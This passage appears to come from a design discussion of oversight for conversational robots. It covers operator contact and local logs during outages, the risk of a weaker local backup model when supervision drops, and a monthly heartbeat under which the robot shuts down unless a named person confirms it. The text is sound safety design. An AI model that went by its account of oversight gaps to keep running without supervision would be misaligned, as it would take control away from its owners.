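Since Euclid doesn't need the internet, its owner can choose any of the four responses when the connection fails. The owner could keep a live operator by running a cable to a screen at the guard's desk. Euclid also stored text logs locally, without audio or video, so someone can still read a robot's conversations the next day if it has no connection.

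A small local model can serve as a backup that keeps a cloud robot talking through an outage, but it is probably weaker than the cloud model. By the rule above, L then goes up just as the operator loses contact. Stored answers would be a safer backup, though they would make conversation duller.

If the owner of a cloud robot goes bankrupt or forgets about it, somebody eventually stops paying for the server and the robot shuts down. A local robot has no such crude safeguard, and could keep giving directions to the wards of a closed clinic for as long as it had electricity. Its builder could prevent this with a monthly heartbeat, in which the robot asks a named person to confirm that it should continue and shuts down if nobody does.
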